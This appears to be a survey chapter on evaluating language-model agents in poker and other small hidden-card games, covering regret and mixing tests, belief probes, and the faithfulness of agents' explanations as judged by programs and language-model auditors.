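Provost and colleagues suspect that frequency mistakes are widespread among language models playing full-size poker. The models seem to look for the best action for the hand they hold without considering which other hands they would play the same way, so their actions reveal too much about their cards.

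### Eight tests of three small models

Kingston and colleagues' study is the most detailed attempt to apply such scores at every decision. They tested Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. All three are small models that answer without extended reasoning. Each played the five small games against four opponents:

- a program that bets at every opportunity
- a program trained by playing against itself
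- the computed equilibrium strategy
- a program that estimates the hidden cards by Bayes' rule and plays a best response, assuming that its opponent follows the equilibrium.

The Bayesian program fell back on a fixed policy in Goofspiel and Dark Hex, so it adds little in those two games. The tests cover 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, each with ten runs of 1,000 hands. The table lists the eight properties and the results at temperature 0 for agents with no memory of earlier hands.

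| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Does play stay the same when the actions have new names? | Outside Dark Hex, play shifted by up to 0.21 (Qwen), 0.38 (OLMo) and 0.19 (Mistral) in total variation distance |
| Payoff sensitivity | Does play stay the same when every payoff changes by the same formula, which leaves the best action unchanged? | Average shifts of 0.02 to 0.12 |
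| Adaptivity | Does the agent do better against an opponent as it sees more hands? | Requires memory; no clear result even with it |
| Randomisation | Does the agent have lower regret than a player acting at random? | Clearly lower in 16 of 20 combinations for Qwen, 12 for Mistral and 9 for OLMo |
| Calibration | Are the stated probabilities better than equal probabilities? | Clearly better in 30 of 41 usable combinations |
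| Sequential rationality | Is play closer to the reference than random play in situations that equilibrium players avoid? | Closer in three of nine cases, further away in three, unclear in three |
| Beliefs | How accurate are stated beliefs, and do actions agree with them? | Discussed below |
| Value of information | Does the agent choose moves that reveal useful information? | Dark Hex only; Qwen's perfect score came from repeating one action |

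OLMo had clearly higher regret than random play in seven of its 20 combinations. A win rate against weak opponents could easily hide this.

In the randomisation test, Kingston and colleagues score regret instead of action frequencies, because at temperature 0 an agent nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Regret can't detect mistakes in how often an agent chooses each action, so the test doesn't measure how well an agent randomises.

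### Actions that never change

Before asking whether an agent's actions fit its beliefs, an evaluator should check that the actions depend on the situation. Kingston and colleagues group the prompts in which an agent has the same seat and the same legal actions. In Kuhn poker, for example, a second player facing a bet can fold or call with any card. If the agent takes the same action on every prompt in a group, they count all its decisions in that group as independent of the state of the game.

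In 14 of the 60 combinations, the agent never saw two different prompts in the same group, so the test is uninformative. In another eight, the computed strategy's most likely action also never changes, so a constant action is not evidence of a fault. Among the remaining 38 combinations, the model's action never varied with the state in 10, varied in every group in eight, and varied in only some groups in 20.

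Nine of the ten constant cases come from OLMo and Mistral. OLMo never varied its action in Kuhn poker against any opponent, or in Leduc poker against the program that always bets. Mistral never varied its action in Leduc against any opponent. The tenth case is Qwen playing Goofspiel against the self-trained program. An agent that always responds to bets the same way in Kuhn poker is certain to make mistakes that lose value, because it must either fold its kings or call with its jacks.

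The same models varied their actions in Kuhn poker. Mistral did so in every group against three of the four opponents, and Qwen did so against all four. A constant action in one game, with one prompt and one temperature setting, therefore doesn't mean that a model cannot respond to its cards.

### Withholding unreliable scores

Kingston and colleagues report a belief score only if it can count as evidence about the model. Their software withholds the score and prints the reason when there are fewer than 30 usable decisions, or when it cannot match the stated probabilities to the possible hidden states. It does the same if an agent repeats one action and one stated belief across prompts that should lead to different beliefs.

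Each of the 60 combinations has three belief scores: calibration, belief error and agreement between belief and action. The rule admits 123 of these 180 scores. It excludes all three scores for 19 combinations in Goofspiel and Dark Hex. In 12 of these combinations the agent kept meeting the same situation, in two there were too few distinct games, and in five the agent failed to change its belief when it should have.

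The rule is lenient in that OLMo's Kuhn scores pass because its stated beliefs changed, although its actions never did. An action that never changes can still agree with a belief about half the time by chance. Kingston and colleagues therefore also report agreement for only the combinations in which fewer than half of the decisions were blind to the state.

### Belief error and its baselines

When the models ran without memory at temperature 0, the average distance between stated belief and equilibrium posterior was 0.250 for Qwen, 0.283 for OLMo and 0.288 for Mistral. For comparison, Kingston and colleagues scored two simple baselines on the same decisions. One gives every possibility equal probability. The other takes the correct posterior at the agent's first decision in a hand and never updates it.

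| Model | Stated belief | Equal probabilities | No updating | Stated belief, later decisions | Equal probabilities, later decisions | No updating, later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.353 | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.180 | 0.423 | 0.460 | 0.419 |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.167 | 0.428 | 0.450 | 0.417 |

Over all decisions, every model was further from the posterior than the stand-in that never updates. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the stand-in has no error by construction at the first decision of a hand, and a second player's first decision may already follow a bet. For example, when the second player holds the queen in Kuhn poker and faces a bet, the stand-in gives the king a probability of 75%. An agent that ignored the bet would give it 50% and have an error of 0.25.

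The equal-probability stand-in is weak in Kuhn poker for a different reason. It must be spreading its probability over all three cards, including the one in the agent's own hand, because its average error on later decisions is as high as 0.67, and equal probabilities for two cards can never be more than 0.5 from the truth. Beating it in this game therefore shows little more than that a model rules out the card it holds.

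The later decisions are the fairest test because the opponent has acted again by then and the correct belief has usually changed. All three models' errors rise to about 0.42. Qwen does better than the stand-in that never updates, and the other two do about equally well. In Kuhn poker, Qwen's error on these decisions is 0.50, the same as the stand-in's, so on this measure it gained nothing from the opponent's later action.

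### Agreement with the stated belief

A player choosing at random would sometimes pick the best response to its own belief. Kingston and colleagues compute this chance level at each decision as the share of legal actions that are best responses. It averages 0.50 in Kuhn poker but only 0.12 in Liar's Dice, where an agent may have 12 legal actions.

| Model | Agreement with stated belief | Chance level | Margin over chance where actions respond to the state | Agreement at temperature 0.2 |
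|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.528 | 0.376 | 0.19 | 0.535 |
| OLMo | 0.390 | 0.361 | −0.04 | 0.434 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.375 | 0.17 | 0.402 |

OLMo's agreement of 39% is weak evidence that it can act on its beliefs, because a random player would have reached 36%. When combinations with mostly constant actions are excluded, OLMo falls slightly below chance. Qwen's margin is the best supported because it is based on 12 combinations, compared with four for each of the other two models.

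Correcting for chance can also change which game shows the stronger link between beliefs and actions. Qwen's actions agreed with its stated beliefs 63% of the time in Kuhn poker and 44% in Liar's Dice. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement in Kuhn poker but only 14% in Liar's Dice, so the link was much stronger in Liar's Dice.

The tolerance for ties also affects the scores. Calling and folding with the queen are exactly equal in the true equilibrium of Kuhn poker, but a computed strategy is never exact, so one of them will look slightly better. Kingston and colleagues count two actions as tied only if their values differ by less than a millionth of a payoff unit. When they widened the tolerance to 0.01, Qwen's agreement in Kuhn poker rose from 63% to 78%, and its chance level rose from 50% to 65%. The margin over chance stayed at 13 points, which is a good reason to report the margin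 instead of the raw percentage.

An agent's actions may agree poorly with its stated beliefs because it acts on more accurate beliefs that it doesn't report. If so, its actions should fit the equilibrium posterior better than they fit its stated beliefs. Kingston and colleagues compared the two fits and found almost no difference. Qwen's margin over chance was 0.18 against its stated beliefs and 0.19 against the posterior, and the two margins were also close for each of the other two models. The study therefore gives little sign that the models acted on accurate beliefs they failed to report.

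### The wording of the prompts and the temperature

Kingston and colleagues' main alternative explanation for the low agreement is that only the belief prompt tells the agent to assume an opponent that nobody can exploit. Suppose an agent holds the queen and thinks that most players bluff too much. When asked for its belief about an unexploitable opponent, it might report a 20% chance of a jack. When asked to act against an unspecified opponent, it might assume a 40% chance and call. The scoring would count this as a contradiction, even though only the agent's assumption about its opponent had changed. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment with matching prompts. Until they do, the results show that two of an agent's outputs disagree, but not that the agent fails to act on its beliefs.

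The belief results hold at temperature 0.2, where belief error ranged from 0.252 to 0.298 and Qwen's actions still matched its stated beliefs most often. The results on constant actions changed much more. Including combinations in which the reference is also constant, the action never varied in 16 of 46 combinations at temperature 0, but in only five of 50 at temperature 0.2. OLMo went from never varying its action in Kuhn poker to varying it in every group.

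That doesn't necessarily mean OLMo began to use its cards. At temperature 0.2, a model occasionally picks a less likely answer, which can break up a constant pattern even if the card had no influence. A better test would compare how often the agent calls with each card. An agent that calls with 5% of its jacks and 5% of its kings is still ignoring its hand, even though its actions vary.

The effect of memory was equally fragile. For each of the 15 model-game pairings, Kingston and colleagues added a running summary of earlier hands, and then a transcript as well. Memory reduced constant play in nine pairings at temperature 0, but in only four at temperature 0.2.

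### Frontier models against perfect play

Much stronger models make far fewer mistakes that lower their expected winnings in small games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards. They computed the equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games in their benchmark and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy, playing each deal from both seats.

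When players swap seats, no strategy can do better than break even on average against an equilibrium. The five frontier models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. Since the equilibrium program never adapts to its opponent, those losses must come from choosing actions with lower expected value.

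The interval for the frontier models is so wide that small mistakes could go undetected, so the scores for individual decisions are more informative. Shadarevian and colleagues computed the regret of 66,306 decisions from 24 of the solved games, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a zero-regret action in 99.1% of its decisions, and in more than 98.5% on the hardest third of the games. For the frontier models as a group, the rate fell from 98% on the easiest third to 93% on the hardest. For the weakest models, it fell from 89% to 69%.

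Those figures for hard games come from only two of the benchmark's 16 hardest games, because the other 14 were too large to score. The models' results differ most in those 14, so evaluators can best measure perfect play in the games that are least useful for ranking strong models.

### How well frontier models randomise

Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether models choose actions with the right frequencies, using situations in which every optimal strategy mixes actions. They gave each model the same prompt ten times, measured the distance between its answers and the equilibrium mix, and subtracted the distance that a perfect player would show by chance.

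The queen in Kuhn poker shows why this subtraction is necessary. A perfect player calls one time in three, but over ten hands it might call twice or five times, so its observed frequency would be off by about 0.12 on average. An agent that always folds is off by 0.33, which leaves 0.21 after the subtraction. GPT-6 Astra's average was 0.19, and it changed its answer in only 9% of the situations. GPT-5.4 was closest to the correct mix, at 0.07, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.39. The Google models' scores are not comparable, because they were run with a fixed random seed and repeated the same answer.

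This fault can go unnoticed in ordinary game logs. In decisions from the tournament, GPT-6 Astra's distance was only 0.02, but each situation came up just a few times. If the Kuhn queen came up only once, a perfect player would be 0.44 from the correct mix on average, because its one action must be either a fold or a call. An agent that always folds would be 0.33 away, so after the subtraction it would appear better than a perfect player. Repeating the prompt tests for mixing much more reliably than waiting for the situation to recur.

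Poor mixing gave opponents little to exploit in these games. If every other decision followed the equilibrium, an opponent that knew a model's habits in these situations could gain about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. Losses from poor mixing can be much larger in other games. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock, for example, loses every round to an opponent who notices.

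In one of the generated games, as in Kuhn poker, a player holding the queen must decide whether to call a bet. The deck has three cards, and both players know who holds the queen. In equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability 9/13, so the bettor has the jack 9/22 of the time, or about 41%. At that probability, calling and folding with the queen are equally good.

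GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both derived this equilibrium in their written reasoning. The rest of the field didn't play it, and almost every bet came from a player holding the king. GPT-5.4 folded its queens, which was the right response to such opponents. GPT-6 Astra bluffed with its jacks against a Llama model that called every time, and lost six chips per bluff. DeepSeek V3.1 also called every time with the queen. It put the chance that the bettor held a jack at 50%, so its calls followed from its belief, but the belief was wrong for this field.

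GPT-6 Astra, the tournament leader, scored well below average in this game. Its bluffs had zero regret by the equilibrium standard, but they lowered its score because its opponent, Llama, always called. In a single deal without memory, GPT-6 Astra had no earlier hands from which to learn this.

### Losses in full-size poker

GPT-5.4 ranks near the top of GENSTRAT but lost 17.8 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI. Poor mixing can't explain the difference, because neither GTO Wizard AI nor GENSTRAT's equilibrium programs exploit mistakes in how often a player chooses each action. The model must be choosing lower-value actions more often in full-size poker, or losing more when it does.

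An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still lose heavily. Suppose it makes three decisions a hand and plays perfectly except for one mistake every 50 hands, which loses nine big blinds. It would have zero regret in 149 of every 150 decisions, or 99.3%, but lose 18 big blinds per 100 hands. These figures are invented, but a mistake that large is quite possible when each player starts with 200 big blinds. In a GENSTRAT game that Shadarevian and colleagues describe in detail, each player has 10 chips and antes 3, so there is much less to lose.

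Full-size poker also gives a model more ways to go wrong, because the model has to keep track of suits, up to five shared cards and several rounds of betting, and then choose from a wide range of bet sizes. The fall in zero-regret decisions between GENSTRAT's easy and hard games is consistent with this, although hold'em is far larger than any of the games Shadarevian and colleagues solved. An evaluator should therefore report average regret in chips alongside the percentage of perfect decisions, because the percentage counts every mistake equally.

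### Beliefs read from activations

A model may contain better information than the beliefs it states. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu looked for such information in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. They used linear probes, which predict a hidden fact from a weighted sum of the activations.

To build a probe for an opponent's card, the researchers record the model's activations just before it acts, in many games where they know the card. They fit the probe's weights on some of these games and test the probe on others, without changing the model. If the probe predicts the card well, the activations contain information about the card in a simple form.

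They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in three kinds of game:

- repeated games in which two players choose between two actions and a table gives the payoffs
- a larger Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three betting rounds
- The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know a secret word and tries to hide it.

In four of the five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe. An evaluator who relies on stated beliefs alone may therefore underestimate what a model has inferred.

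A probe could compute some of what it predicts instead of reading it from the model's activations. To check, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor directly on the information in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the activation probe at predicting how often an opponent chose each action, which requires little more than counting. For harder quantities, such as the game's equilibrium, it was near chance, so the model had computed something that wasn't directly available in the prompt.

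Even the probed beliefs were unreliable. The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. The correlation between the two fell by more than half by the tenth round of the repeated games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The models' beliefs also moved too little in response to later evidence, so a short test could miss the problem.

The researchers then asked how much the models would have won by acting on these beliefs. In about 95% of the repeated games, a best response to the probed belief earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, this response achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible for a player who knew the opponent's strategy. The same pattern appeared, less surprisingly, with the models' stated beliefs.

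This is stronger evidence of a gap between belief and action than Kingston and colleagues' agreement scores, because it measures the payoff lost. However, it doesn't depend much on probing, because a simple count of earlier rounds estimates the relevant belief, the opponent's action frequencies, almost as well as probing does. The models failed to make an easy calculation from evidence in the prompt. They also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first. In a further test with GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions and returned in games with three.

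Changing the activations had only a modest effect. The researchers pushed them in the direction the probe associated with a different belief, then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it would make if that belief were true. The choices moved that way in about 70% of the repeated games, where chance is 50%, and about half the time for gpt-oss-20b in poker. The model may be poor at using the belief, or the probe may have found only part of the information that drives its choice. Okcu and colleagues similarly conclude from their grid experiments that such measurements can show that the information is present and the action doesn't fit it, but don't identify the cause.

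What counts as a belief is also disputed. A probe finds the most accurate information it can extract, whether or not the model uses it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a different test, taken from philosophy: it is useful to attribute a belief to a model if doing so predicts what the model will do in new situations. By that test, an agent that reports a 50% chance of a jack but always folds the queen doesn't act as if it believed its own report.

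A simpler check is to give the agent the information and see whether it can use it. In one GENSTRAT experiment, models played against programs whose full strategies appeared in the prompt. Shadarevian and colleagues scored the models on five solved games, from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.02 and 1.01, matching the best response within sampling error. Without the strategies, they scored 0.81 and 0.71. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 in both conditions. GPT-5.4 and Claude would therefore benefit from better information about their opponents, while Llama would first have to get better at using it.

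## Checking the reasons an agent gives

A language-model agent that folds a queen in Kuhn poker may explain, "A bet usually means a king." An evaluator with the log can check an explanation like this in three ways.

| Check | Question | Example of a failure when a player holding the queen faces a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Are the stated reasons true of the game? | "The opponent may also have a queen." (The deck has only one.) |
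| Inference | Does the conclusion follow from the reasons? | "A jack is 40% likely and I need 25%, so I should fold." |
| Execution | Does the agent do what it concluded? | "I should call," followed by a fold |

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action. An explanation can pass all three checks without being faithful. For example, an agent could fold every queen out of habit and each time give the same true statement as its reason.

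### The knowing-doing gap

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models against conventional poker programs in Leduc poker and limit Texas hold'em. All eight lost to the programs that approximate an equilibrium. The researchers then read the models' reasoning and identified three faults. The models relied on heuristics, such as treating a hand as strong because it held a face card, where a professional would estimate odds. They got facts wrong, such as the strength of their own hand. They also showed a "knowing-doing gap", in which they reasoned towards one action and then took another.

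To measure these faults, the researchers took 20 explanations from each of five models and had GPT-4.1-mini score them from 0 to 2. For heuristics, 0 meant pure intuition and 2 meant reasoning based on probability or game theory. For facts, GPT-4.1-mini also received the chances of winning and likely hands from a separate program. For consistency, it judged whether the reasoning implied the action taken, and gave 1 if the reasoning was mixed. The table shows the Leduc results. The last two rows show versions of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers trained.

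| Model | Principled reasoning | Facts | Consistency | Average chips won over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 | −135.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 | −9.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 | +14.0 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on expert-style explanations | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −40.5 |
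| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to consult a poker solver | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.91 | +6.8 |

The untrained models differ most in their facts and least in their consistency. The consistency scores are also hard to interpret, because ambiguous explanations and contradictory ones both lower the score, but only contradictory ones show a knowing-doing gap. A model would score 1.85 if 15% of its explanations were ambiguous and the rest matched its actions, or if 7.5% contradicted its actions and the rest matched.

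An example from Lin and colleagues shows how the faults can overlap. GPT-4o held the king of spades and the ten of clubs before any shared cards appeared. A call cost 1 chip with 3 in the pot, so GPT-4o needed to win 25% of the time to break even, and an odds calculator put its chance at about 60%. GPT-4o wrote that the hand was too weak to continue profitably, concluded that the best decision was to call, and then folded. Its assessment of the hand was wrong, and its conclusion contradicted that assessment. The fold contradicted the conclusion but agreed with the assessment. A judge who compares "the reasoning" with the action could therefore defend either verdict, so it is better to score inference (from reasons to conclusion) and execution (from conclusion to action) separately.

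In the other printed example, Qwen2.5-3B's action matches its reasoning. It concludes that raising is best and raises, although the paper's text describes it as reasoning that it should fold a weak hand and then raising. The model does make factual errors, calling the two of clubs and the ten of hearts a "suited connector", a term for two cards of the same suit and neighbouring ranks. The prompt may have contributed to these errors, since it described each player as receiving exactly one private card and then listed two.

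Lin and colleagues validated their judge on 20 professional-style explanations written by GPT-5, and it gave all of them full marks. A judge that gave everything full marks would have passed this test too. They also adjusted the scoring instructions until the judge reproduced their own scores on a small set of good, medium and poor explanations, but they don't report how it scored poor explanations it hadn't been tuned on.

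The trained models provide better evidence that an explanation can sound expert and be wrong. Training on about 5,000 expert-style explanations, followed by reinforcement learning, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for principled reasoning above o4-mini's. Its factual score barely changed, and it still lost heavily. In one hand, this model wrote that the equilibrium strategy calls with probability 1 and that "regret tables" supported calling. It had no such tables, and calling wasn't a legal action. Giving the model access to a solver fixed most of the factual errors, but it sometimes chose a different action from the one the solver recommended.

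A program can sometimes measure the gap without a judge. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs.

The prompt asked the model to score each option by combining the option's past payoffs with a bonus for options it had rarely tried, and then to act on the scores. The model's calculations identified the right option in 89% of cases. The researchers separately counted how often the model then chose that option, and concluded that models often fail to act on their own calculations.

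### Finding the conclusion in the text

Yufeng Wang (2026) argues in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* that the gap lies mostly in inference and hardly at all in execution. Four copies of the same model played Texas hold'em at one table, each with a different prompt. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, then a line beginning "DECISION:", then the action in a machine-readable format.

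Wang used two programs to find the agent's conclusion. One searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and usually took the last match. The other read the decision line.

| Model | Contradictions, phrase search | Replies in which the search found a conclusion | Contradictions, decision line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% |
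| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 33.3% | 44% | 0.0% |

The sample sizes indicate that both programs read the same replies, so the difference comes from the measurement, not the models' behaviour. Agents mention several actions while reasoning, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", so a phrase search can easily pick the wrong one. The search did worst on DeepSeek's reasoning, which was the wordiest.

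This result applies beyond poker. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared ways of classifying whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint in the prompt, and found that measured faithfulness changes with the classifier. A phrase search counts any mention of the hint, while other classifiers apply different standards.

The near-zero rates are still weak evidence that the agent reliably carries out its decisions. It writes its decision on one line and its action on the next, so it only has to copy a word. Agreement between the two lines doesn't show that the earlier reasoning influenced either one.

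### A correct rule and a wrong conclusion

To test inference, Yufeng Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 50 hands with a prompt that required four labelled lines: its equity (its chance of winning the pot), the pot odds, a rule, and its decision. The prompt dictated the rule:

- fold if equity is below the pot odds
- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds
- otherwise call.

In the example Wang prints, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25, and correctly calculated the threshold for raising as 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. It then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" 0.30 and decided to call. It carried out that decision correctly, but the inference was invalid because 0.42 is 0.12 above the threshold, so the rule required a raise.

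The agent chose the reference action in 60.6% of 791 decisions. Its stated equity was within 0.15 of a simulated estimate in 68% of decisions. Among the errors that Wang could interpret, the agent misapplied a correctly stated rule to reasonable inputs in 65%, badly misestimated its equity in 19%, and was close to a threshold in 16%. In 97% of the misapplications, the agent called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. Its stated equity exceeded the threshold by 0.22 on average, which is too much for rounding to explain.

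The rule is bad poker strategy because a player can use pot odds to choose between calling and folding, but not between calling and raising. Suppose a two-player hand has the same equity and pot odds, with 300 chips in the pot, 100 to call and no later betting. Calling wins an average of (0.42 × 300) − (0.58 × 100) = 68 chips. If the agent puts in 300 instead and the opponent calls the extra 200, the agent wins an average of (0.42 × 500) − (0.58 × 300) = 36 chips. The raise wins less because the agent puts in more chips with a hand that loses more often than it wins.

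Raising is better if the opponent folds often enough. In this example, the opponent must fold about 12% of the time if the agent's equity stays at 0.42 when the opponent calls. But opponents tend to fold their weak hands, which lowers the agent's equity against the hands that remain. If that equity is only 0.30, the opponent must fold about 36% of the time. The rule ignores both how often the opponent folds and how the agent's equity changes after a call.

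The rule is even worse when nobody has bet. The pot odds are then zero, so the rule requires the agent to bet any hand with more than a 5% chance of winning. If the agent sensibly checks a weak hand, that counts as an error.

Wang argues that the errors can't be arithmetic slips, because slips would go in both directions. That is reasonable, but excessive caution is not the only explanation for the one-sided pattern. The rule raises far too often, so a model that knows some poker would depart from it in the same direction.

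The objection doesn't affect the comparison of the two parsers, which doesn't depend on good play. A narrower version of the inference result also holds. The agent claimed to apply the rule and never wrote that it was unsuitable, yet it reached a conclusion that the rule excludes, so its written derivation doesn't explain its decision. But the evidence comes from one model, which could restate the rule correctly just by copying it from the prompt.

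Wang's test doesn't support the further claim that giving agents the rule doesn't help them follow it. The prompt's rule was to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, but the scoring required a raise when equity exceeded them by more than the 0.05 margin. An agent that called with equity of 0.42 against pot odds of 0.25 therefore lost a mark for following its instructions. The 60.6% agreement also doesn't show how well the agent plays poker.

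A fairer test would use decisions for which the rule is correct. When the opponent has bet all their chips and nobody else is in the hand, the agent can only call or fold, and the pot odds determine the right choice once the equity is known. If the agent still wrote "0.42" for its equity, "0.25" for the pot odds and then "fold", no further knowledge of poker could justify that conclusion.

Other agent tasks show a similar gap between knowing facts and acting on them. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that this gap was the main source of error for every strong system on an agent benchmark, and that it had several causes. Some systems failed to combine facts they had read correctly, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next sub-goal. One model read the situation almost perfectly, and telling it the next sub-goal improved its score by 16 points. Giving it more facts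 never helped as much. Each cause would need a different fix, so the term "knowing-doing gap" is more useful for describing the problem than for explaining it.

### The three views in TriEx

TriEx, the framework from Wang and colleagues, checks explanations against more of the decision trace. It collects three views of each decision:

- The first-person view is the agent's explanation and tags. The tags label its hand weak, medium or strong, describe its attitude to risk, and name a goal such as minimising losses or bluffing.
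- The second-person view is the agent's profile of each opponent. It has five numbers between 0 and 1, for risk tolerance, aggressiveness, bluffing, readiness to call, and tendency to reach a showdown. The agent revises them after each hand, and the software limits each change to 0.05.
- The third-person view is an audit of the other two by a rule-based program and by language models.

Six language models played 50 matches of 30 hands with the five rule-based players. The auditors labelled the models' explanations as faithful, rationalised or uncertain. An explanation counted as rationalised if it contained contradictions or implausible justifications, or left out beliefs relevant to the decision.

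| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to language-model auditors | Rationalised, according to the rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

According to the language-model auditors, the share of rationalised explanations roughly doubled after the first betting round and then stayed about level. Average faithfulness scores fell at that point for all six models. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents' explanations become less faithful to the decision process as the game becomes more complex.

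The audit can't establish that, because it compares explanations with the cards and the action, not with the process that produced the action. The auditors' instructions require a low score if the agent calls its hand "medium" when it is "strong" in the reference. An agent that honestly misjudged its hand and acted on that misjudgement would therefore look like one that invented a justification. Hands are harder to assess once shared cards appear, so more honest mistakes could produce the same rise.

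The reference may add to the problem, because it assumes that the opponents hold random cards. After two rounds of heavy betting, an agent may be right to call a hand "medium" even though it would be strong against random cards. An agent has more betting to take into account later in a hand, which is also when the auditors found more rationalisation.

The rule-based check has a different weakness. It classified all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, compared with 11% of the others, and high-risk actions became more common as hands went on. They don't explain the whole increase, because without them the share of actions classified as rationalised still rises from about 7% before the shared cards are dealt to about 27% at the end. The rise in mismatches between explanation and reference therefore looks real, but its cause is uncertain.

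### Editing an agent's picture of its opponents

An evaluator can run a more direct experiment with the opponent profiles by changing one number and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Wang and colleagues first checked whether the profiles matched the opponents' behaviour. The models' scores for aggressiveness soon matched the known order of the rule-based players, but their scores for risk tolerance, which is harder to observe, diverged.

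They also report strong correlations between individual traits and gameplay statistics, but each correlation is based on only five opponents. Two random rankings of five opponents have a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, one time in twelve. For each trait, they reported whichever statistic from a set fitted best, which makes high values even more likely by chance.

They then edited the aggressiveness or risk tolerance of an opponent and had the model repeat the decision, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The edits were large, moving a value of 0.5 up to 0.92 or down to 0.08. The model's action changed in 26% of cases for aggressiveness and 27% for risk tolerance. The researchers report that 89% and 88% of the results, respectively, were consistent with the expected direction.

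But the models also changed their actions when nothing had been edited. In the repeated runs for aggressiveness, an average of 25.3% of actions differed from the original log after an edit, and 24.6% differed after a rerun without one. The number of changed actions is therefore not evidence that the edits had an effect.

The evidence for an effect depends on whether actions changed in the expected direction, but Wang and colleagues give no formula for directional consistency. If an unchanged action counts as consistent, the reported figures are close to what chance would produce. If 26% of actions changed at random, half of them in the expected direction, consistency would be 74% + 13% = 87%. The results for individual models fit this reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed its actions least often and had the highest consistency on both traits, while Llama 4 Maverick changed most often on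 risk tolerance and had the lowest.

The average shifts in behaviour also show little difference between upward and downward edits. Qwen3-32B raised 4.2 percentage points more often when the opponent's aggressiveness went up, and 3.8 points more often when it went down. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded about 5 points less often in both cases. A model that used the aggressiveness number sensibly should respond differently to opposite edits. An evaluator could test this directly by counting only the decisions on which the upward and downward edits led to different actions.

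The profiles are part of the prompt, so the experiment tests whether a model responds to text it has been given. Even a clear effect would not show that the profile is the agent's internal belief, because the model might respond the same way to a profile written by someone else. To find evidence of a belief, the evaluator would have to remove the profile, leave only the record of play, and see whether the agent still treats an aggressive opponent as aggressive.

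### Language models as auditors

Both the TriEx audit and the scores from Lin and colleagues rely on language models to judge explanations, because people can't read thousands of traces and a program can't easily decide whether a paragraph supports a decision to fold. An evaluator still needs to know which of these judgements to trust.

Wang and colleagues compared six language-model auditors with a rule-based check of pot odds, stack sizes and raise sizes. Rank correlations between the auditors' faithfulness scores and the check ranged from 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.39 for Grok 3 Mini, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was weaker in harder situations, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 for weak hands but only 0.06 to 0.22 for strong hands.

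These figures depend on more than the auditors' accuracy, because the rule-based check tests whether the action was reasonable and doesn't take the explanation into account. An agent that makes a bad decision and honestly explains its bad reasons should score badly on the check and well on faithfulness. A separate comparison used a rule-based check that did look for contradictions and missing claims in the explanations, and the correlation was 0.78. However, the auditors' prompt contained similar rules, which accounts for some of that agreement.

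The auditors were more consistently accurate about the direction of an agent's errors than about their size. When asked whether an agent ranked an opponent too high or too low on a trait, they were right 95% to nearly 100% of the time. When they scored how well the profiles matched the opponents' behaviour, the correlation between their scores and the true mismatch ranged from 0.12 to 0.72. Qwen3-32B had the lowest correlation, although it was right about direction 96% of the time.

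The direction task was easy because the auditor received both the agent's numbers and the correct statistics. To catch an agent that rated player A more aggressive than player B when the statistics showed the reverse, the auditor only had to compare two rankings, which a short program could do without error. The results support asking auditors for categories and comparisons instead of scores out of five, but they don't show that auditors can detect an unfaithful explanation.

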